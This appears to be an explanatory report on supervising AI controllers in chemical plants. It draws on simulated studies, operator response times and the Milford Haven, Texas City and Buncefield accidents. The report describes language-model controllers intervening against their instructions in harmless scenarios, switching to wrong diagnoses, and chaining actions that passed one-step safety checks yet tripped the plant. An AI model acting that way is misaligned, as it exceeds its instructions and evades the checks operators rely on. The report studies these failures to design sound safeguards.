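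Avoiding trips was also an easy test. Alhazmi ran 64 more varied scenarios without language models, comparing fixed responses across five types of disturbance. Switching on the overrides at the first opportunity kept the plant running in every case. Judged by trips alone, the scripted supervisor did slightly better than full control in this larger set, completing 191 of 192 runs against 189. But it was the worse system, because it spent about eleven times as many time steps outside the plant's operating constraints and intervened in 78 of the 135 runs that needed no intervention.

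### Wrong diagnoses and unnecessary interventions

The models were clearly better at diagnosis than the scripted supervisor's rule table. Their final diagnosis was correct in 93 of 156 runs (60%), compared with 3 of 39 (8%) for the scripted supervisor. A correct diagnosis could help an operator with repairs as well as with the next control move.

The timing of the diagnoses was much less impressive. Sonnet-5 at high effort started with the correct diagnosis in only 10 of 39 runs, so an operator who relied on its first explanation would have had the wrong cause about three times in four. It named a correct cause at some point in 33 runs, but stuck with one in only 22.

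The 60 runs that needed no intervention covered the five harmless scenarios, each with three noise patterns and four model configurations. The models acted in 40 of these runs, even though their instructions were to leave self-correcting disturbances alone and the summary included an exact forecast of the next six hours if nothing changed. One intervention caused a trip. The plant kept running in the other 39 runs, so a count of trips would not show those interventions, but they changed the plant's settings for no good reason.

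### Three trips that the checks did not prevent

Only three of the 156 runs with models ended in a trip. All three involved the level in the stripper, and every action that reached the plant had passed both checks.

Sonnet-5 at low effort overfilled the stripper when the feed composition changed and the production target rose at the same time. It wrongly diagnosed a sticking valve, switched on the overrides and made four changes to vessel levels before it switched on the composition trims, 4.6 hours into the run. The resulting swing in liquid tripped the plant at 11.6 hours. At high effort, with the same noise, the model identified the composition problem, switched on the trims an hour earlier and cut production in stages, and the plant survived. This is only one matched pair, so it illustrates how a wrong diagnosis can do damage but is weak evidence of how much reasoning effort helps in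 general.

(It isn't clear whether the checks rejected anything in the low-effort run. Alhazmi reports in one place that none of the three trips involved a rejection, and in another that the forward simulation vetoed two proposals during this one.)

GLM-5.2 caused a trip in a scenario where it should have done nothing. The feed composition was varying at random and the reactor pressure was near normal. The model diagnosed several faults at once, and between 4.0 and 9.6 hours it switched on the overrides, cut production by a quarter, switched on the trims and moved two setpoints. Together these actions set off a large oscillation in the vessels downstream, which drained the stripper and tripped the plant at 16.5 hours.

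GLM-5.2 also overfilled the stripper during a change of product grade. It had correctly diagnosed a disturbance in the feed composition and switched on the trims. About half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. The setpoint changes it made on that basis led to a trip at 22 hours.

The forward simulation missed these sequences because it tested one action at a time over six hours, while liquid built up or drained away over 10 to 22 hours. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a vessel is 50% full, trips at 100% and has no level control of its own. One action makes the level rise by 3 points an hour. The six-hour simulation ends at 68%, so the action passes. Six hours later, with the vessel at 68%, a second action increases the rise to 5 points an hour. This simulation ends at 98%, so the second action passes too, but the vessel trips 24 minutes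 after the simulated period ends.

Rejecting the next proposal might not help, because the earlier actions have made it dangerous to do nothing. A person or another program has to notice where the sequence of actions is leading and reverse it.

The checks made no difference to the best-performing Sonnet-5 configuration. Alhazmi repeated its 39 runs without the forward simulation, then without either check, and the model avoided a trip every time. In the original runs, the forward simulation had not vetoed any of the model's 468 decisions. One likely reason is that the model could test actions on the same simulator before proposing them. The check could therefore also miss a simulator error that had misled the model.

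### A missing line in the plant summary

One of the largest errors came from how the summary presented the plant. Alhazmi's first version listed each safety limit with the remaining margin and the estimated time until the plant would reach that limit. For example, if the pressure is 100 kPa below its limit and rising by 20 kPa an hour, that time is five hours. Production targets appeared only as raw numbers beside the measurements.

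In one scenario, the target for product G dropped from about 54% to 40%. Sonnet-5 at high effort was given both the target and the measurement but took no action in any of the three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Alhazmi then added the difference between target and measurement to the summary, in the same format as the safety margins. The model switched on the composition trims in all three runs, and the error fell to 0.2 points. Across all nine grade-change runs, the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 points.

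A single subtraction had fixed the problem, without any change to the model or its instructions. Whoever designs the summary therefore partly decides what the AI controller responds to, much as a display affects what an operator notices. Engineers who test such a controller need to test the summary with it, and retest both when either changes.

### Safeguards and how often a person must take over

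Alhazmi derives five safeguards from these failures:

- A gate blocks any intervention when the forecast shows that the plant will stay within its safety limits and targets by itself.
- The model must keep a verified diagnosis unless new measurements contradict it.
- The checks cover sequences of actions, and reject quick reversals of setpoints that could set off slow oscillations.
- A monitor compares the measured levels and pressures with what the earlier actions should have produced.
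- If the two diverge, control passes to a simple automatic routine that moves the plant to a safe state, or to an operator.

The gate is attractive because instructions alone had failed to restrain the models. But a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios suggests that it may leave people running the plant much of the time. Without the gate, the model managed the plant for the whole run. With a conservative version of the gate, it managed the plant for only 41% of the run before control returned to a person. Over 48 hours, that would leave about 28 hours of human operation. Even without the gate, replacing the exact simulator with one that did not include the disturbance led to a handover, and the model's share of the run fell to 84.5%.

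Four scenarios are too few to show where the right balance lies. Still, a plant that added such a gate to make its AI safer might need its operators more often, and at awkward moments, so it could not also use the AI to justify having fewer of them.

### How far the results carry over

The models had an advantage in the simulator that no real plant could offer. Both the model's own trials and the forward check started from the exact values of all 50 variables that define the plant's state, and included the disturbance already under way. Real operators and controllers have to infer the state from noisy instruments and may not know what has changed. Alhazmi chose this deliberately so that nobody could blame the failures on poor predictions, which makes the failures more convincing than the successes.

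The study covers one simulated plant. Each model had one attempt at each combination of scenario and noise, so a repeat might produce a different set of trips. The loops available to the models were also enough to fix every dangerous scenario, which would not be true of many real upsets.

Most importantly for supervision, no human operators took part, so the study can't show whether an operator would have left the harmless disturbances alone, or would have noticed the stripper filling and stopped the model in time. Comparing the model with operators is feasible, since Ung (2025) built a simulator, PER4Mance, on the same Tennessee Eastman process for research on how operators use AI diagnoses when many alarms sound at once.

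### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) found similar problems when language models handled faults in a simulated reactor and distillation column. With no model, 18 of 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. Three of the four models reduced that to between five and eight in most set-ups, whether or not a check screened their actions. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, rule-based checks cut stops from 13 to 7, but having it review its own proposals raised them to 15.

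Some interventions in *OperAItor* also drained a vessel. When a drum began to leak, one model running without a check lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no model. *ADMITBench* (2026) argues that even a correct diagnosis does not make the recommended action acceptable, because the action may be unauthorized, break a procedure or be physically inadequate.

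In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Compared with model predictive control alone, adding the language model cut the error to about a third when the column had to reach its targets from an unfamiliar operating point, but made it about ten times larger when the column was already on target and had to resist a disturbance.

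In six of ten runs with one such disturbance, Rosenthal's model moved its targets to follow the drifting column instead of correcting the drift. A check that simulated the next 30 minutes allowed the early changes because each looked safe by itself. It limited the damage by blocking later changes, but could not bring the column back to its specification. Adding one clarifying instruction to the prompt eliminated the behaviour in all ten runs, so a small change in wording helped more than the check, as it did with Alhazmi's summary.

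Slow responses are another obstacle. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the models worked, and the average decision took from 8 seconds to almost 7 minutes, depending on the model and the check. One pump failure in their simulation stops the plant in about 7 minutes if nobody responds. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes trials on a small laboratory heater, where response times varied and results were hard to reproduce. The emulated version of the heater also paused for 30 seconds at each decision.

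Two studies tried different ways to limit the risk. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested models on a simulated mixing unit and a stirred reactor, and passed control to a safety system if no acceptable plan emerged in time. Schall, in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, used models only to advise operators on the Tennessee Eastman process, and checked the advice against fixed rules. However, an operator may not have time to judge that advice during a fast upset.

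## Is there time for a person to step in?

An operator can prevent an accident only if there is enough time to notice the problem, act on it, and let the process recover before harm occurs. There is usually enough time when a problem develops over hours. In many fast upsets, there is too little time even for an operator who makes no mistakes, so the plant has to rely on an automatic trip.

### How much time the process allows

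Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the resulting harm if no person or system intervenes. It depends on the chemistry and the equipment, so training operators doesn't lengthen it.

When something goes wrong in a plant, some of the time to respond passes before anyone can know about it. Ed Marszal runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the committee for IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems. He gives the example of a reactor whose cooling pump fails. The coolant keeps flowing for a while, then heat builds up, and the temperature has to climb out of its normal range before it reaches the point that sets off a safeguard. The reading also lags because the sensor sits in a metal sleeve that must warm up first. All this can take minutes. Engineers overlooked this delay so often that in January 2025 the committee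 was planning a new term for only the time left once the safeguard can react.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time left after an alarm:

$$t_{\text{left}} = \frac{x_{\text{harm}} - x_{\text{alarm}}}{\text{rate of change of } x}$$

Here $x$ is a measurement such as pressure. They call the result process safety time, although the standard starts counting at the failure, which supports Marszal's point. On the xylene column they studied, the high-pressure alarm was set at 0.9 bar and the design limit was 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by a hypothetical 0.5 bar a minute, the operator would have (5.3 − 0.9) ÷ 0.5 = 8.8 minutes.

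Akintoye and Harrow then simulated three upsets: a blocked vapour outlet, a loss of refrigerant that overheated a compressor, and a valve that drained the base of the column after the feed stopped. Each left the operator well under 20 minutes to respond, and 20 minutes was the low end of the range they used as a minimum. They concluded that these alarms could not count as a protection layer, meaning a safeguard that can stop an upset from becoming an accident without relying on the other safeguards.

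### What the operator has to do

Akintoye and Harrow divide the operator's response into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. The process then needs time to respond.

**Noticing** a problem is quick if an alarm sounds and someone is there to hear it. Without an alarm, it can take hours. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) count at least four hours if the plant relies on an operator who makes rounds every four hours. If it relies on laboratory samples, they add up the time between samples and the time it takes to get a sample to the laboratory, analyze it and report the result.

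**Diagnosing** includes working out whether the alarm is real. Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes to diagnose a clear alarm on a simple process and 10 on a complex one, if the operator has a troubleshooting guide. They rely partly on 1983 estimates for nuclear control rooms, which put the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90% after 10 minutes and 99% after 40. They give no figure for a fault that nobody has seen before, because a plant cannot count on the operator's response to it, but these faults are a large part of the reason for keeping an operator beside an AI controller.

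**Deciding** can be slow because the safe choice is often expensive. According to exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a shutdown at an oil refinery can easily lose more than $1 million of production an hour. In autonomous mode, the operator must also decide whether to stop the AI, and some operators at Yokkaichi telephoned a colleague first.

Acting takes seconds at a keyboard and much longer if someone has to walk to a valve. The process then takes time to respond. A column full of hot liquid doesn't cool the moment the steam valve closes, so the operator has to finish acting well before the harm would occur.

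### The minimum times that engineers use

Of the common minimum times allowed for a person to respond, the longest is 20 to 30 minutes, for an alarm that counts as a protection layer. Akintoye and Harrow take this figure from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems. Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reported the release of a fourth edition in December 2024, so the figure is best read as an older rule of thumb.

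Bridges and colleagues accept much shorter times for responses that operators have practised. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives no specific time in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, which states that operators should have "sufficient time" to complete a defined response before the condition escalates.

| Time for the operator | Where it applies | Source |
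|---|---|---|
| At least 20–30 minutes | Alarms that count as a protection layer | EEMUA 191 (2007), cited by Akintoye and Harrow |
| More than 10 minutes | Practised responses that need work out in the plant | Bridges and colleagues |
| More than 5 minutes | Practised responses made entirely from the control room | Bridges and colleagues |
| "Sufficient time" | All alarms | HSE |

Drills partly support the shorter figures. Bridges and colleagues report 98 tests of 12 critical alarms at three companies. A supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card that described an alarm, then timed the response. The average response time for each alarm was between 2 and 7 minutes. Operators were allowed 10 to 30 minutes, depending on the alarm, and nobody failed.

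In the drills, the operators learned of the problem from a card, so they did not have to notice it themselves. They also had only one clearly described problem, and the plant had already defined the right response. The drills are therefore weak evidence about an operator who has to pick out the problem from a full screen while an AI controller is still moving the setpoints, though they are good evidence that trained people carry out a known response quickly.

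### Four minutes short

Suppose that harm comes 20 minutes after a deviation begins and that the alarm sounds at minute 8. The operator has 12 minutes left. These are invented but plausible times for the response:

| Stage | Minutes needed | Finished at minute |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm | 2 | 10 |
| Diagnosing the fault and deciding what to do | 7 | 17 |
| Acting | 3 | 20 |
| Process response | 4 | 24 |

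The response takes 16 minutes, and the operator finishes acting at minute 20, just as the harm occurs. To prevent the harm, the action had to be complete by minute 16, only 8 minutes after the alarm, so the operator is 4 minutes too late.

Those 8 minutes would meet the five-minute minimum for a control-room response. They would also meet another rule used by Bridges and colleagues, that the time allowed should be no more than half the process safety time. Bridges and colleagues also require adding up the time each stage takes, and only this check shows that the plan fails. A minimum time helps rule out hopeless cases, but meeting it doesn't show that a particular response will work.

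A warning 10 minutes before the alarm would give the operator 22 minutes, with 6 to spare.

An AI controller can also shorten the time a person has to step in. If it compensates for a fault by opening a valve, the temperature may stay normal until the valve is fully open. Suppose this delays the alarm from minute 8 to minute 13. If the harm still comes at minute 20, the operator has 7 minutes instead of 12, and must also find out what the controller has been doing. In other cases the compensation would slow the upset itself and give the operator more time, so engineers have to work through each fault separately.

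### What a check every half hour can catch

If a controller acts once a minute and an operator checks it every half hour, the controller makes 30 moves between checks. Whether the operator can step in on time depends on how fast problems develop.

If the same 20-minute upset triggers no alarm, the operator has to find it during a check. Diagnosis, action and the process response still take 14 minutes, so the check has to fall within the first 6. With checks every 30 minutes and an upset equally likely to begin at any moment between them, the chance of that is one in five, and even this assumes that the deviation is visible from the start. To be sure of catching it in time, the operator would have to check every 6 minutes, or 240 times a day.

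If a vessel takes ten hours to overfill, at least 19 half-hourly checks would come early enough for the same 14-minute response. The operator could miss the problem several times and still prevent the overflow. As a rule, checking works if the interval between checks plus the time needed to respond is shorter than the time before harm occurs.

Slow drift is also easy to overlook, because the level changes little between checks. A level that rises by 4 points an hour changes by only 2 between half-hourly checks, which may look like ordinary variation. To recognize the drift, the operator needs a trend over several hours or a comparison of inflow and outflow. In one of Alhazmi's simulated runs, the trip came seven hours after the language model's late correction. That left time for about 14 half-hourly checks, but each would have helped only if the operator could see where the level was heading.

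Fast upsets need an automatic safeguard, whether a person or an AI is running the unit. A 16-minute response would be too late for the seven-minute pump failure that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated.

### Milford Haven and alarm floods

The example assumed one alarm. In a real upset, one fault often sets off many, because pressures, levels and flows in connected equipment leave their normal ranges. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm flood as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

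The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales had a far worse flood on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm that morning disturbed several units, and operators spent about five hours trying to steady the unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve that should have let liquid out of a column was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering and eventually overfilled the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

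HSE's investigation found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about 25 times the rate IChemE gives as an example of an alarm flood. An operator who spent only five seconds reading each alarm would need 23 minutes to get through them.

The vessels had been filling for hours, so the flood of alarms was only part of the cause. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists as causes screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down. Comparing the liquid going in with the liquid coming out could have exposed the false valve reading while there was still plenty of time. No screen showed that comparison, and the alarms made it harder for the operators to stop and work it out.

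The investigators recommended changes to match:

- Displays should give an overview of the process, including a balance of material in and out where that is useful.
- Safety-critical alarms should stand out from the rest, and there should be few enough for an operator to follow.
- The ultimate safety of the plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.
- Training should prepare operators for the stress of an incident and make clear when to shut down.

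Alarm floods remained common afterwards. An undated Energy Institute briefing compares EEMUA's recommended peak of 10 alarms in ten minutes with actual peaks of 180 to 350 across several industries. It also reports that 35% of alarms were high priority in practice, against a recommended 5%. These figures are old, and plants may have improved since.

An AI controller that holds a unit steadier should cause fewer nuisance alarms on ordinary days. That is weak evidence about what happens when a storm or power dip pushes the process outside the conditions the controller can handle. If the controller then hands the unit back to the operator, its message may be listed among hundreds of other alarms.

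### One operator, more units

When a unit needs little attention, a company is tempted to give its operator another. Suppose an operator used to spend 20 minutes an hour adjusting one unit, and an AI controller reduces this to 5. In theory, the same person can now run four units with no extra work.

That calculation works only while all four are steady. Suppose the storm upsets two units at once, and early warnings give the operator 22 minutes for each. The operator notices both warnings within 2 minutes, then diagnoses and fixes the first fault by minute 12. That unit recovers by minute 16, with 6 minutes to spare. The operator can start on the second unit only at minute 12 and finishes at minute 22, so it doesn't recover until minute 26, which is 4 minutes too late. Being responsible for a second unit has cancelled the time gained from the early warning.

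Units share steam, electricity, cooling water and weather, so one problem can upset several of them at once, even though upsets may rarely coincide by chance. A company therefore has to judge staffing by the worst credible upset. HSE commissioned a method for this after noticing that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. The method, described in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001), tests whether the people on shift can detect an incident, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time. It identifies teams that are too small but does not calculate the right size.

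One part consists of yes-or-no questions about specific accident scenarios. For example, what is the longest time the operator is away from the control room, and could a situation become unrecoverable within that time? How would the operator learn of an alarm while away, and is there a backup? What if the operator falls over out in the plant? The other part covers twelve matters, such as training, fatigue and the management of change, each graded on a ladder with a line between acceptable and unacceptable.

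The question about absence also applies to an operator who supervises several AI-run units. In the storm example, the operator stays in the room but does not attend to the second unit for ten minutes while dealing with the first. An assessor should treat those ten minutes as an absence and ask whether someone else can take over the second unit in time.

Better software may not make up for a smaller crew. Brabazon and Conlin describe experiments at nuclear simulators in Finland and Norway that varied crew size and control-room design across five accident scenarios. With conventional displays, larger crews did better. With highly computerised displays, an extra person seemed to help little, but those displays increased the workload, especially in small crews, contrary to what vendors had assumed. These findings are a reason to measure workload in AI-controlled plants, though the results there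 may differ because the experiments date from the 1990s and did not involve AI controllers.

Brabazon and Conlin advise taking one step at a time. A company that installs better alarm software, for example, should gain experience with it before changing the staffing. It should assess the new staffing arrangement beforehand, adjust the plan until it scores at least as well as the old one, and assess it again within six months. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) adds guidance and a further ladder for automated plant.

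A company may study a new controller carefully but barely examine the new staff rota that comes with it. HSE has found that companies often analyse organisational changes less thoroughly than changes to the plant, which weakens their defences against major accidents. Giving each operator more units because the AI is doing well is an organisational change, even if the equipment stays the same.

### Do early warnings restore the lost time?

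Suppliers could reply that software can warn the operator before the alarm does. Honeywell reports that its pilot projects gave an average of 5 to 10 minutes' warning. In the example, 5 minutes would turn a 4-minute shortfall into a 1-minute margin, and 10 minutes would leave a 6-minute margin. If a fault develops gradually, the extra time could let the operator make a routine correction and prevent an accident.

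In the 10-minute case, however, the warning has to arrive 2 minutes before the deviation begins, because the alarm sounds 8 minutes after it begins. That is possible if something measurable comes first, such as a pump that vibrates for an hour before it fails. If a pump stops without such signs, no software can warn of it before minute 0. The margin is then at most 4 minutes, and the program will use some of that to distinguish a real change from noise.

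Even if warnings come 10 minutes early on average, many could come too late. If half come 18 minutes early and half only 2, the operator in the example fails half the time. A buyer should ask what share of warnings come early enough for each serious fault.

False warnings also take time. Suppose a unit has one serious upset a month and the software catches 90% of them, but also gives one false warning a day. Only about 3% of its warnings would be real. Operators would have good reason to wait for the ordinary alarm, and the extra minutes would be lost. Early signs are also fainter than late ones, so they can take longer to diagnose. If diagnosis takes 13 minutes instead of 7, the 6 spare minutes are lost even when the warning is real and the operator acts on it at once.

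Finally, the warning must be independent of whatever went wrong. Bridges and colleagues do not count an operator's response as a protection layer if one failure can disable both it and another layer. If the warning software reads the same faulty level sensor as the AI controller, the controller may overfill the vessel while the software forecasts a normal level. A separate sensor would give the operator a chance to find out. If the vessel can overfill faster than the operator can respond, that sensor must also be connected to an automatic trip.

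## What can a dashboard hide?

An operator who supervises an AI controller usually works from a dashboard, a screen that summarises the state of the plant or the AI. Its readings can be correct and steady while a fault grows, because the controller is compensating for it. They can also be wrong, as they were before two major accidents in 2005. With an AI controller, the dashboard may also show figures that no instrument measured, such as the AI's confidence in its next adjustment.

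### A leak that the level display doesn't show

Suppose a 100-cubic-metre tank is half full and receives a steady 4 cubic metres of liquid an hour. A controller keeps the level at 50% by adjusting the outlet valve, which is normally 40% open. Then a drain at the bottom starts to leak into a closed sewer, where nobody can see it, and the leak grows by 0.05 cubic metres an hour each day. Each percentage point of valve opening lets through 0.1 cubic metres an hour, so the controller has to close the valve by half a point a day to hold the level.

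| Day | Level on the screen | Outlet valve | Flow in (m³/h) | Flow out (m³/h) | Leak (m³/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% open | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 35% open | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 50% | 20% open | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 50% | Closed | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 85 | 35% | Closed | 4.0 | 0 | 4.25 |

The level stays flat for 80 days. By then the valve is fully closed and the controller has nothing left to adjust, so the level starts to fall. The tank is almost empty by day 89. An operator who watched only the level would have noticed the fault nearly three months after it began, with only a few days left to deal with it.

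The integral term in the controller's formula removes the level error that would otherwise show an operator that the valve has moved. A controller with only the proportional term can hold the valve away from its normal position only while the level is off target. If it moves the valve by 2 points for each point of level, the level must stay 10 points low to keep the valve 20 points further closed, and an operator could see that. The integral term keeps adding up the error until the level is back at its setpoint. The valve can then stay 20 points further closed with no error on the screen.

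The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control. Gradual failures are harder to identify than sudden ones, so Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than copy the human ability to degrade gracefully.

Two other quantities would have exposed the leak. One is the valve position. If it normally wanders by 3 points either way, the drift would stand out after about a week. The other is the mass balance, which compares what goes in with what comes out and what stays:

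$$\text{unexplained loss} = F_{\text{in}} - F_{\text{out}} - \frac{dV}{dt}$$

Here $F_{\text{in}}$ and $F_{\text{out}}$ are the measured flows and $V$ is the volume in the tank. If each flow meter could be wrong by up to 0.08 cubic metres an hour, together they could show a false loss of up to 0.16 cubic metres an hour. The leak exceeds that on day 4.

The balance needs good meters on both flows, which many tanks don't have, but it is harder for a controller to disguise. The valve's position alone doesn't identify a leak, because the valve would close in the same way if less liquid were coming in. An AI controller that could also adjust the inflow might compensate for a leak by changing both flows. On day 40 it could hold the level by closing the outlet by 10 points and raising the inflow by 1 cubic metre an hour, and either change might pass for routine optimisation. The balance would still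 show 5 cubic metres an hour going in, 3 coming out and 2 missing.

Putting the balance on a screen isn't enough, though. Bainbridge pointed out that operators will not keep watching a display if the automatic control rarely fails, and that a computer that can work out the right values should also be able to do the checking. She therefore wanted the automatic system to look for unusual movements, which for the tank means raising an alarm about the unexplained loss.

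### Texas City, 23 March 2005

Operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a 52-metre-tall distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) traces part of the cause to what the operator at the control board could see.

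The level transmitter covered only 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. It weighed a metal body that hung in the liquid and became lighter as the liquid rose. Once the body was fully submerged, adding liquid no longer changed the reading, but heating the liquid lowered it, because hot liquid is less dense and pushes up less.

In tests after the accident, the submerged transmitter read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. When the tower overflowed, the liquid at its base was at about 150°C and about 0.55 times as dense as water, so the screen showed 78% (0.55 ÷ 0.705). Because the liquid's density falls as it heats up, the display labelled as a level was in effect tracking temperature.

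| Time | Level on the screen | Height that this implied | Actual height of liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The false reading was convincing because it fell as the tower warmed, which the operator expected from earlier start-ups. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded, but it had failed, and its silence seemed to confirm that the level was fine. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had for years been too dirty to use.

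Comparing the flows into and out of the tower could have exposed the error. The operator had closed the valve on the tower's bottom outlet after a misunderstanding about which product could go to storage. At 10:10, 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower, while a faulty meter showed 4,100 leaving. The two numbers were on different screens, and the control system did not subtract one from the other. Even with the false outflow reading, subtracting them would have shown 15,900 barrels a day collecting in the unit, or about 105 cubic metres an hour. The start-up procedure didn't tell the operator to calculate the difference or explain how.

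The operator also had little time to look for the second number during the start-up. By BP's assessment, running the three units on that control board took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift even when all of them were steady. The CSB noted that the screens at Milford Haven in 1994 had the same gap.

At Texas City, a person had closed the valve. No automatic controller masked the problem and no AI was involved, so the accident is better evidence about readings that are wrong but plausible. An operator will question an absurd reading, but a wrong one that follows the expected trend can go unnoticed for hours. To catch it, the operator needs a measurement of something else, displayed where the two can be compared.

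### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 3:05 a.m. the level on the screen stopped rising, although the tank was still filling. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof. The vapour exploded just after 6:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that burned for five days. These times come from *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards.

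The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. All three of its alarms relied on the same reading, so none sounded. An independent switch should have shut the pipeline valves, but nobody had fitted the padlock needed to keep its test lever in the working position.

A flat line is a good sign when a unit is running steadily, but a bad one when a tank is supposed to be filling. The pipeline was delivering 550 cubic metres an hour until shortly before the explosion. At that rate, the level in a 6,000 cubic metre tank should rise by about 9% of capacity every hour if nothing is drawn off. The tank overflowed about two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and anyone who could compare the flow with the level would have had good reason to suspect the gauge long before then.

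The control room supervisors could not easily make that comparison because they had no display of the flow in that pipeline. They also did not know when the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour. In theory they could calculate it from how fast the tank filled, but that relied on the gauge, and tanks could be filling and emptying at the same time. Later versions of the gauging software could sound an alarm when the level and the filling data did not match.

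The screen layout made things worse. Supervisors could see only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back, behind four others. They had come to rely on the alarms to control filling. This is an understandable way to look after many tanks, but it leaves the operator unprotected if the instrument that triggers the alarm fails.

The screen also had a red emergency "stop" button that was supposed to close the valves at the tanks. Nobody had ever made it work, and several supervisors didn't know that. Buncefield had no AI controller either, but the button is relevant to any plant that relies on an operator to stop an AI controller from a screen. Somebody has to press the button in a test and check that the equipment responds.

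### Licensed operators and false indications

Accident investigations can't show how often operators catch a false reading, because investigators are called in when operators have missed one. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau tested this directly in a pilot study at Idaho National Laboratory, *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (2019). They were interested in deliberate deception, such as the 2010 attack in which the computer worm Stuxnet took over centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility while the control-room displays falsely showed normal operation.

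Two licensed operators worked as one crew in a full nuclear simulator. In one type of scenario, two valves opened when they should have stayed shut, letting reactor coolant into pipework not built for the pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck open. The crew faced each type once with accurate indicators and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. Unrelated faults were mixed in so that the crew would not learn what to expect.

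The reactor core had enough cooling in every run. Workload and the operators' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between runs with true and false indications. These results are encouraging, but one crew is too few to establish much. The runs with true indications came first, while the operators were still learning the panels, and automatic safety systems helped protect the core. After the first day, the operators also stopped trying to diagnose each fault and just followed the procedures, as they would at work.

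The operators noticed the deception when indicators did not respond as expected to their control actions, and they joked that one scenario "could be a cyber-attack". An operator who watches an AI controller takes few actions and so gets few of these clues. The AI's own actions could provide such clues if the screen showed each action beside the response it should produce.

### What an AI controller adds to the screen

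An operator can check a level reading against a sight glass, a second gauge or a flow balance. But no instrument measures an AI controller's aim, next action or confidence, because these come from the AI's own calculations.

Confidence is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose a level sensor sticks at 50% while the vessel fills, and the controller was trained on thousands of cases where the level was 50% and leaving the valve alone was right. Until the vessel overflows, the dashboard might show 95% confidence in doing nothing. That figure may be a fair estimate of how well the policy works when the readings are true, but operators can't tell from it that this reading is false.

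A displayed aim can be too vague to be useful. An operator who reads "Minimise steam use" can't tell how much the controller will let the level vary to save a tonne of steam, which depends on weights in the reward formula. A forecast of the controller's next move is more concrete, but it will be wrong if the process no longer behaves as it did in training.

The dashboard may also depend on the AI's inputs. Experion Cognition substitutes a calculated value for a faulty reading. If that value goes to both the controller and the screen, the two will always agree, so their agreement doesn't tell the operator whether the value is right. Bainbridge repeated a 1977 suggestion that plants wire the main process readings directly to their displays and use computer-generated screens for the detail. On an AI-run unit, engineers could do something similar by labelling calculated values, showing the raw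 reading beside them, and keeping at least one important measurement that the AI does not use.

Two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how dangerous hidden automation can be when a sensor fails. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviews the case for the nuclear industry. The aircraft had conventional software, not AI, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and the pilots had to struggle against a system whose behaviour they could not understand. Boeing had assumed that the software would run reliably in the background, so nothing in the cockpit showed when it was active, and the flight manual did not mention it.

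Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that designers should display everything. Stability control in cars works silently and saves thousands of lives a year. They also cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which showing operators how the automation worked risked overloading them and distracting them from their main tasks.

### Displays of intentions and limits

For the leaking tank, a useful display would show the value the controller is set to hold, what it has changed and how much further it can move the valve. On day 40 the valve is 20% open and closing by half a percentage point a day. At that rate, it will be fully closed in 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 days. Engineers can calculate this without knowing anything about the algorithm, so the method works as well for a neural network as for a PID loop.

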